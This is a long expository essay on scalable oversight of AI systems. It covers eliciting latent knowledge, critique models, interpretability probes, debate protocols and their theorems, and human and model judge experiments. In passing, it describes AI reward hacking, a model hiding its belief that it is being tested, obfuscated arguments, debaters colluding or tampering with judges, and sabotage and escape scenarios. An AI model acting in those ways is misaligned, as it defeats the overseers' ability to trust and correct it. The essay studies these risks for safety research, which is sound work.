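No unaided person could meet this standard for a much stronger system. Proponents of amplification hope that it could help her do so, since an overseer helped by many copies of a model might know everything that one copy knows. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which this assisted overseer inspects the model whenever the target of its training changes. But she learns what the model knows partly from the model's own copies. The plan therefore seems to need copies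 that are honest at the start, when they are weak enough for her to check, and that stay honest in every later round.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, published a report that reduces the difficulty to a single puzzle. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the owners still see a diamond, though the AI may have detected the theft. The owners want to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what the AI knows. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, who wrote the report, call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

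The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. One reporter that would do well on these cases translates the AI's knowledge into plain language. Another works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. The two reporters' answers differ when there is a picture in front of the lens, but the owners can't label that case correctly unless they have already discovered the trick. Friedl and colleagues later treated the same pair formally, as an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, and correct feedback fails to separate those two for the same reason.

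With more cameras and some AI assistants, the owners could label harder cases correctly, and a reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would start to get them wrong. But a reporter could learn to imitate the better-equipped owners instead. The report also considers training that favours simpler reporters. This could favour imitation if the AI represents the world very differently from people, because translating its knowledge might then be more complicated.

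Like confessions, a solution would help much less when the AI is mistaken than when it is deceptive, because even a perfect translator would pass on the AI's false beliefs. At best, the manager might ask whether the AI had considered Schedule 4 and learn that it hadn't.

### Asking what is wrong

The manager can also ask a second system to criticise the review, much like the bug reports in Leike's example of an AI-written codebase. If the critic points to a problem in Schedule 4, she can confirm it by reading the schedule, whether or not the critic is honest. She learns much less if the critic reports no problem.

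Suppose the critic would expose 60% of wrong reviews, and she always recognizes its false alarms. If it exposes no error, her confidence in the review rises from 75% to 88%. If the critic tends to miss the same errors as the first system and would expose only 5% of wrong reviews, her confidence rises to just 76%.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The researchers also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't express as critiques, so a critic may not mention a flaw that it has, in some sense, detected.

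In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model and a weak one together on school mathematics problems. The strong model, the prover, had to get the weak one, the verifier, to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

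The more recent *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a verifier that scores mathematical proofs and lists their faults. The verifier could have earned full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek added a second check on whether the listed faults were real. It then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The second check makes a claimed fault more trustworthy when no person has time to confirm it, but a fault the verifier doesn't list can still get past both checks.

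### Reading the system instead of asking it

An overseer who only asks questions sees only the system's outputs. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* notes that methods that rely on outputs can't reach knowledge a model holds but doesn't express. Interpretability researchers try to reach it by examining the model's activations.

One tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal while a model works. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and the manager doesn't know in advance what has gone wrong with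 her review.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more open-ended tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

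But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could presumably include a plausible but false detail as long as the second model could still rebuild the activation. Both models also start as copies of the one under study, so an overseer who relies on the description is again trusting a model's claim without checking it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

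*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* grants that a deceptive system would probably find its internal processes much harder to fake than its answers, but argues that reading those processes has equally deep problems, including the difficulty of getting a complete picture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a complete picture will still be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could play a different part in combination with others. Finding a problem this way is therefore much better evidence than failing to find one, as is also true when a critic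 looks for flaws.

Demand for these tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

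Lindsey's team used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. Turning activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. The team thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

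## Having a second strong system dispute the answer

If a critic finds nothing wrong with the contract review, the manager may be little better off, because the critic may have the same blind spots as the system that wrote the review and may not have searched very hard. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, which gives the critic an incentive to search harder. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the system the judge picks as the winner, at the other's expense. A challenger that lets a flawed review pass therefore misses a reward it could have won.

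### Narrowing the dispute to one point

Suppose one system, the defender, claims that the contract limits the firm's liability, and the other, the challenger, denies it. The manager can't judge ninety pages, but she can judge a paragraph. The debate leads her to the right one like this:

1. The defender splits its claim into three: clause 31 caps the liability, no other clause removes the cap, and no schedule removes it. The challenger disputes the part about the schedules.
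2. The defender sorts the nine schedules into three groups and claims that each group leaves the cap in place. The challenger disputes the group that contains Schedule 4.
3. The defender makes the same claim about each schedule in that group. The challenger disputes the one about Schedule 4.
4. The defender makes the claim about each of Schedule 4's three paragraphs. The challenger disputes the second paragraph, and the manager reads it. It removes the cap for late deliveries, so the defender loses.

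If every claim splits into three, four challenges can reach any of 81 passages, and the manager reads only one of them.

If a claim is false and the smaller claims would together establish it, at least one of the smaller claims must be false too. The challenger can dispute that one, and the same reasoning applies at each level until the defender has to stand by a false claim about a single paragraph. If the original claim is true, the defender can support it with true claims at every level, so the challenger won't reach a mistake whichever claims it disputes. The manager still has to check that each split is complete. If the defender had mentioned only the clauses, everything it claimed about them could have been true and its conclusion still false. The challenger can point out a gap like this, which the second expert in Ought's experiment had no way to do.

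Twenty challenges of this kind could reach any of about 3.5 billion passages. Now suppose the defender claims that a computation of about a trillion steps, run on a computer with a modest memory, ends in "yes". The judge asks the defender what the memory contained halfway through, and the challenger picks the half that contains a mistake. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After 40 challenges only one step remains, and the judge can carry it out herself.

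Two debaters with unlimited computing power can show a judge the right answer to exactly the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory (the class PSPACE). A single prover can do the same, by Shamir's theorem.

The second debater helps when the answer depends on human judgment. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate a formula at points like 7 and 4, where a lawyer's judgment is undefined. In a debate, the one remaining step can be an ordinary question for the lawyer, such as whether a penalty is fair. This is why the debate theorem holds for any oracle, unlike Shamir's. If an AI reports whether the number of yeses among 1,000 answers is even, random checks will usually miss a single false answer, but a challenger that knows the lawyer's answers can identify it.

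All of this depends on the challenger finding the false claim at every level. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which sounds reasonable because an opponent needs to find only one weak point in a story the liar has to defend in full. In the theorem, the assumption holds automatically because the debaters have unlimited computing power and can work out which claims are false, which a real challenger might not be able to do.

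### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters, like the judge, have limited computing power. In its simplest form, the defender follows agreed instructions to carry out a task and writes down every step. Where the instructions call for human judgment, it writes down what a person would answer. The challenger can accept the whole transcript or name one step as wrong. If it names a step, the judge checks only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and consults a person when the step calls for human judgment. If the challenger accepts the transcript, the judge accepts the result.

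The challenger can find a false step by doing the task itself, which takes about as much work as the defender did. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, a single human judgment would settle the debate, however long the transcript was. But someone must have written the instructions for the task, and both systems need enough time to carry them out in full.

People don't always agree, so the full protocol described by Holland and colleagues uses probabilities. At each step, the defender estimates how likely the next entry is to be a yes. For example, it might estimate that 70% of lawyers would call a certain penalty fair. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and this number decides whether the transcript continues with a yes or a no. The challenger can stop the debate at any estimate it thinks is wrong. The judge then has people answer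 that question many times, and the defender loses if the share of yeses is too far from its estimate.

A dishonest defender could shade every estimate by an amount too small for the judge to notice, so the protocol requires a kind of stability. The computation must have some modest number K such that, if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every judgment, then

$$\left|\,\text{change in the probability of the final result}\,\right|\le K\delta$$

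If the final result is one judgment drawn at random from 1,000, K is 1, and shifting every estimate by 0.1 percentage points changes the chance of a final yes by at most 0.1 points. If all 1,000 judgments must be yes, K is 1,000, and lowering each judgment's probability of yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of a final yes from 100% to 37%.

A high K also increases the number of samples the judge needs. In Holland and colleagues' statement of the protocol, the number needed for one disputed estimate grows with the square of K but doesn't depend on the length of the task. It is in the tens of millions when K is 1 and a million times higher when K is 1,000. Those figures come from a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer samples, but they suggest that the protocol is poorly suited to a conclusion that needs 1,000 separate judgments to go the right way.

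### When a debater is mistaken

The theorems guarantee that a debater can win by being honest and right. They don't say much about one that is honest and wrong.

Suppose only the defender has overlooked Schedule 4. This is the best case for debate, because the challenger can point the manager to the paragraph, and she can confirm the mistake without trusting either system. If the challenger exposes 80% of wrong reviews this way and persuades her to reject 5% of right ones, her confidence in a review that survives the challenge rises from 75% to about 93%.

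The challenger can err too. If it picks a false claim 95% of the time at each level, it reaches a false paragraph 81% of the time after four levels, but only 36% of the time after 20. A defender can also lose with a true conclusion if it supports that conclusion with one false claim. A lost debate therefore shows that the argument was bad, but is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Repeating the debate would help if the error was random, but not if it was persistent.

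Errors that both debaters share are harder to handle and may well be common. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training a model by having it debate a copy of itself, which keeps the two sides equally capable but also gives them the same false beliefs. Each debater starts by stating an answer, and if both state the same wrong one, neither argues for the right one.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 reviews are wrong, and the challenger shares the defender's error in 150 of them. It exposes 80% of the other 100 wrong reviews, but also persuades the manager to reject 5% of the correct ones. She should be about 81% confident in a review that survives. If the challenger shared all 250 errors, she should be only 74% confident, slightly less than the 75% she started with before the debate.

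Having the challenger argue the opposing side helps catch some errors that both systems share. Suppose both systems have read Schedule 4 and wrongly concluded that it doesn't affect the cap. A challenger trained to win might still argue that the schedule removes the cap, because that might persuade a judge. When the manager read the schedule, she would find that the argument was right. But if neither system has connected the schedule to clause 31, the challenger won't have this argument to try.

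### Knowing there is a flaw without finding it

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem that arises even when the challenger knows that the defender is wrong. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, and the defender claims that N is prime. The defender argues that no number from 2 to the square root of N divides N. It splits these numbers into ten equal ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor.

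Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. The challenger can run one to establish that exactly one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, and then keep narrowing it down, it would have to factor N, and factoring is hard enough that internet security has long relied on its difficulty. If the challenger guesses, it has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim at each level, and it takes about 300 levels to get down to a single number.

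This is an obfuscated argument. A dishonest defender can produce it with little effort, even if it can't locate the flaw itself, while the challenger can't find the flaw with any reasonable amount of effort.

In this example the challenger could get around the problem by running the quick test in front of the judge, but in many cases it would have no such shortcut. It might detect that a long physics argument is wrong because the conclusion conflicts with much else it has learned, yet be unable to lay all of that out for a judge. A rule about who wins when the challenger finds no flaw doesn't solve the problem. Ruling for the defender lets false claims through, while ruling for the challenger allows it to defeat any long argument, however sound, by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

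Nobody knows how often this would happen in practice. Irving writes that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem. So the scarcity of obfuscated arguments in debate experiments is weak evidence that they are rare. Irving hopes to build datasets that probe for the problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The challenger gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to say which one is false. The defender then picks one of these estimates and asserts that it is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim.

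In the example, the challenger can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor. These are the best estimates anyone can make without knowing where the divisor is. If the defender doesn't know either, it can't pick out an estimate that is wrong in a predictable direction. If it says that 90% is too low for the third range, it will be right nine times in ten, as the estimate implied, so it gains nothing from having hidden the flaw so well.

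But this protocol also needs stability, meaning that an argument's conclusion doesn't change when every estimate is slightly off. In the same example, suppose that N really is prime and a dishonest challenger still gives each range 90%. The defender objects that this is too low for the third range and splits it into ten parts. The challenger gives each part 99%, then 99.9% at the next level, and so on until its error is too small for a judge to see, so the honest defender can't win. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem by handling only stable arguments, which excludes this one.

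Irving also requires that the defender know how to answer the claims correctly. Without this requirement, one could make almost any problem look stable by extending it to a polynomial, as in the sum-check protocol, which always provides plenty of independent evidence. The extension would be useless if the debaters couldn't work out the polynomial's values.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, it holds only on average over a range of questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, it means only that for every dishonest defender, the challenger has some way to win. That way may depend on the defender's strategy in a complicated way, so training would have to find a challenger that keeps adjusting to its opponent.

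### Letting the argument's structure decide what to check

Li and colleagues' own protocol removes both weaknesses, and the challenger in it doesn't need to know which claims are false. In their example, an AI has done a social science research project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender claims that 66 of them meet both conditions.

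If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger that picks a claim at random has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. After 16 such debates, the chance that it has never picked a false claim is below 1%.

If the defender claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one false claim is enough to change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the defender loses immediately if the challenger shows that the argument is this sensitive. They think this is reasonable because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step is suspect if it would fail when a single judgment changed.

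The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. The challenger gives each smaller claim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, and looks for the smallest possible total:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every set } B \text{ of answers whose reversal changes the result}$$

With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 reversals to change the result, so the challenger can give each paper a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The challenger then picks one claim at random, with probability equal to the claim's weight divided by ρ. If the defender's conclusion is false, its false answers form one of the sets B and have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

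Unequal weights can make this much more efficient than ordinary spot-checks. Suppose the conclusion needs both one essential claim and a majority of the 99 papers to be true. If only the essential claim is false, an overseer who checked answers at random would need to check 95 of the 100 for a 95% chance of finding it. The challenger can give the essential claim a weight of 1 and leave the other weights as they were, which makes ρ about 4.9. It then picks the essential claim about one time in five, so 14 debates are enough for the same 95% chance. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues are a special case in which every answer has the same weight.

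If the papers' claims in turn need support, the debate goes down several levels. With d levels, a single debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are four levels, that probability is at least 1 in 256, and about 1,180 debates give a 99% chance of catching the false conclusion. Each debate requires one human judgment, whereas checking the whole tree would require about 96 million if every claim had 99 smaller claims under it.

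Unlike the earlier protocols, this one can expose a mistaken source's false answer even if the challenger shares the mistake, because the challenger chooses by the structure of the argument and not by what it believes about the papers. A person has to be right about the final question, and the agreed rule for combining the answers has to be valid. If both conditions hold, using two copies of a model that are wrong about the same 17 papers won't prevent the false answer from being exposed.

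The protocol penalizes a defender that is right overall but wrong about some details. If 63 of the 66 papers really support the assumption, the conclusion is true, but each debate has a 3 in 66 chance of being about one of the three mistakes. The defender will then lose at least one of the 16 debates about 52% of the time. The overseer could allow a few losses, but would then have to hold more debates to catch false conclusions as reliably.

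It also does little to help the manager. In the debate about her contract, all three parts of every split have to be true, so ρ is 3. A challenger that followed the protocol would have one chance in 81 of reaching any particular paragraph, which is no better than if she picked one at random. A challenger that has read and understood Schedule 4 should take her there directly.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is available only by asking questions. For a tree with four levels in which ρ is at least 4 at every split, a judge and an honest challenger must together ask people at least 251 questions to be right 99% of the time. It may be possible to get around this bound, which doesn't apply to a challenger that can already predict some of the answers. Li and colleagues suggest using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the defender.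 They think it implausible that anyone could examine the inner workings of human judgment, as is done with a computation in Shamir's theorem, since that would mean reading the code that implements that judgment.

### Would honest debaters win?

Unlike a fixed overseer, the opponent in a debate becomes more capable as the defender does, because it is a copy of the defender. The judge's task may stay the same size even as both improve. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest and correct play is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. If those conditions hold and training works well enough, developers could get honest answers from systems whose only goal is to win.

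In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debate, but they must also argue that it has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being mostly honest, that it will stay honest once it is in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors.

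Training can make a system good at debate only if the system tries enough strategies to find the winning ones, and a deceptive system might avoid doing so. Tolerating some errors is realistic in research where serious damage would take many bad actions, but much less realistic for the manager, who has one contract to sign.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes that the debaters have the right incentives and are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. Using two copies of the same model largely ensures that they are equally capable. A defender of debate can answer that we don't need to assume truthfulness, because a system trying to win will be truthful wherever truth is the winning strategy. I find this convincing for the kinds of argument that Li and colleagues' theorem covers. For other kinds, it relies on the original assumption that lying is harder than refuting a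 lie, and obfuscated arguments are a counterexample to that.

Human error is a more serious problem in debate than in random checking. If a lawyer is wrong on 2% of questions, only about one random check in 50 will land on a question she gets wrong, but a debater that can predict her mistakes can try to steer the argument so that it ends on one. Even when the verdict is right, the debaters can influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues show that a debater's choice of accurate-enough statements can reveal more and more about an unrelated matter without reducing its chance of winning.

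The debaters might also break the rules of the debate. A system that plans well enough to find the best arguments might think of tampering with the judge or the scoring, and two systems might collude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued in 2022 that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. None of the theorems about debate rules this out, because they assume fixed rules and rival players. The worry doesn't apply to a system that is merely mistaken, because it has no reason to collude.

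*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, in which Yudkowsky and Irving discussed scalable oversight. Yudkowsky said he expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can solve superalignment, the problem of aligning AI much more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

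But when Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked Irving when would be the right time to slow AI down, Irving answered "Now". Irving also told Reed that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for superintelligent systems all essentially consist of some training of the model's character, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. In a plan like that, debate could miss some errors and still be useful, as long as the other measures caught those errors.

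## Experiments in which weaker judges question stronger systems

A judge who accepts everything an AI says is right exactly as often as the AI is. Judges who question the AI should do better than that, but in the many experiments researchers have run with weaker judges, both people and models, they have not always done so.

### Questioning an assistant that is often wrong

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and influential test at Anthropic of sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. In sandwiching, the AI has to know more than the participants but less than experts, so that experts can mark the results. The AI was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and participants could ask it anything while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection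 of school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, where each question is about a 5,000-word story, and participants had only five minutes with it.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who questioned the model scored about ten points higher than it did on both tasks, but the results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded the best participant on each task, who scored 84% and 89% without help and so didn't need the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which no overseer could rely on in real use.

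The participants credited the gain to their questioning. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and they put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time. Recchia and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants asked an average of 4.5 questions in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they asked nothing. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't mean that asking did harm. But it does suggest a simpler explanation for the gain, which is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

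A rough calculation shows that this could account for all of it. Suppose the participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57%, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they left the rest to the model, which was right 57% of the time when asked directly, they would score about 76%. They actually scored 75%. This assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions people don't know as on the ones they do, which may be too optimistic.

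The story questions are better evidence that questioning can help. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation about a story and its result. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then finding it in the story. This is a real check because a quotation the model had invented would not be in the story.

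### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a guess, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again, spending a median of about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They also taught participants the techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's group.

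The participants' scores rose from 55% to 71% as they learned from the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers.

The 192 participants gave 768 answers. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 of these cases, and participants got 72 of them right, or 38%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model had been right in the other 576 cases, but participants got about 100 of them wrong, so they introduced more errors than they corrected by departing from the model's answers.

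Good questioning produced only 40 of the 72 successes, so it corrected about one in five of the model's mistakes. In those 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, combined its answers to different questions, or did both. In another 20, the model changed its answer between the two occasions and supported the right one when the participant asked. In four, participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the rest, one participant asked an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful.

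Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer. This helped them when the model was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis. Overall, though, their final accuracy (73%) was not clearly better than that of participants who saw no arguments (69%). They were also less inclined to move towards the model's answer and, because the model was usually right, their stated probabilities were less accurate. A chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

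Talking to the model made people too sure of it. The average probability they gave to its original answer rose from 53% to 81%, although they had been told only that it was right most of the time. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since on a typical question the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But a judge who could reliably tell the difference would have lowered the odds on the wrong answers.

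Recchia and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a sample of each participant's questioning to imitate and tested it on 72 new questions. One participant's long conversations worked unusually well, raising its score from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think the length of the conversations mattered more than any skill at judging claims, because it gave the model more opportunity to reconsider its answers, much as asking it to reason step by step does.

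### Twenty minutes of research

Their second study gave people more time and a source other than the AI. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research into its answer.

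People without this guidance finished at 74% and people with it at 73%. Both groups did about as well as they would have if they had simply believed GPT-4. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the guiding questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the answer, and one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

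This reasoning is partly sound. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five and would never count against a right one. Any answer that survives, right or wrong, then deserves 79% confidence instead of 75%. But confidence in the exposed answers should fall to almost zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment it rose, so people must have read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. The manager could easily do the same if she looked up clause 31, saw that it does cap the firm's liability, and took this as support for the review's conclusion.

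### Debate and consultancy

Most experiments with debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single strong system argues for an answer before a weaker judge. In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to QuALITY questions, first in one turn and then in two. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

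Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges couldn't read the story and depended on what the debaters or the consultant revealed. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With GPT-4 in the experts' place, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy, which is no real difference. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 fooled them less often because it struggled to argue well for a wrong answer.

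In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models did beat consultancy on the same kind of task. According to Recchia and colleagues, the study also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate as the consultants improved.

Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on all the types of task. But it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage was small or absent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged worse with a debate than without one. On tasks with a source text, every judge did best by reading it.

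### Giving the consultant the wrong answer

In all these comparisons, the experimenters assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would therefore be right only 50% of the time, however knowledgeable the consultant was, which makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time. Another judge, who watches debates, is right 75% of the time, so debate looks ten points better. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the first judge is right 82% of the time. If the debate judge stays at 75%, consultancy is now more accurate than debate, but accepting every answer the consultant gives is more accurate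 than either, at 84%.

Kenton and colleagues tested this arrangement, which they call open consultancy. The consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a text hidden from the judges, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. The judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge who is equally convinced either way can't do better than accepting every answer, because the answers she rejects are as likely to be right as the ones she accepts.

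They also ran debates in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges were now much better at noticing when the first side was wrong, but somewhat worse at recognising when it was right. Overall accuracy didn't consistently improve. An overseer who wants to avoid rewarding mistakes in training might still prefer this kind of debate. The manager might too, because signing a bad contract costs more than delaying a good one.

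The choice between the two designs depends partly on the kind of failure being studied. A consultant that must defend the wrong answer half the time resembles a deceptive source, and Kenton and colleagues describe this design as a worst case of training on feedback that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A consultant that chooses its own answer resembles a source that is usually right but sometimes mistaken. It may fool judges more easily when it is wrong, because its mistakes fall on the harder questions, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself.

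### As the gap in capability grows

Engels and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI widens. They tested 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, in four games. Overseers had to find a flaw that another model had hidden in a program, stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, identify the killer in the party game Mafia, or judge a debate. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

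They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger if the overseer could use a chain of models in between, each overseeing the next. The estimated success rate was 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% with hidden flaws and 13.5% in Mafia. In debate it was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%.

The models in the study were at most 274 points apart, so the result for a gap of 400 is extrapolated from the researchers' fitted lines. The results within the tested range are more reliable, and for debate they are more encouraging. Better models were better judges but weren't better at winning debates. With hidden flaws, extra ability helped the stronger system more than the overseer, because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

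### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Debate has worked better with more recent models, at least on tasks where a judge can check something. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model attempted programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

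They report a score called macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well just by approving everything. If A is the share of all solutions that the judge rightly accepts, R the share it rightly rejects, and E the share it gets wrong, then

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2A}{2A+E}+\frac{2R}{2R+E}\right)\le A+R$$

The judge's ordinary accuracy is A + R. Macro-F1 never exceeds this accuracy, and equals it when A and R are equal. Each published macro-F1 score is therefore a minimum for that judge's accuracy, which can be compared with the accuracy of accepting every solution. The last column shows how many points of accuracy debate added compared with open consultancy, as reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers.

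| Strong model and judge | Task | Accepting every solution | Judge after debate, at least | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 91% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 77% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 83% | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 74% | 0.6 |

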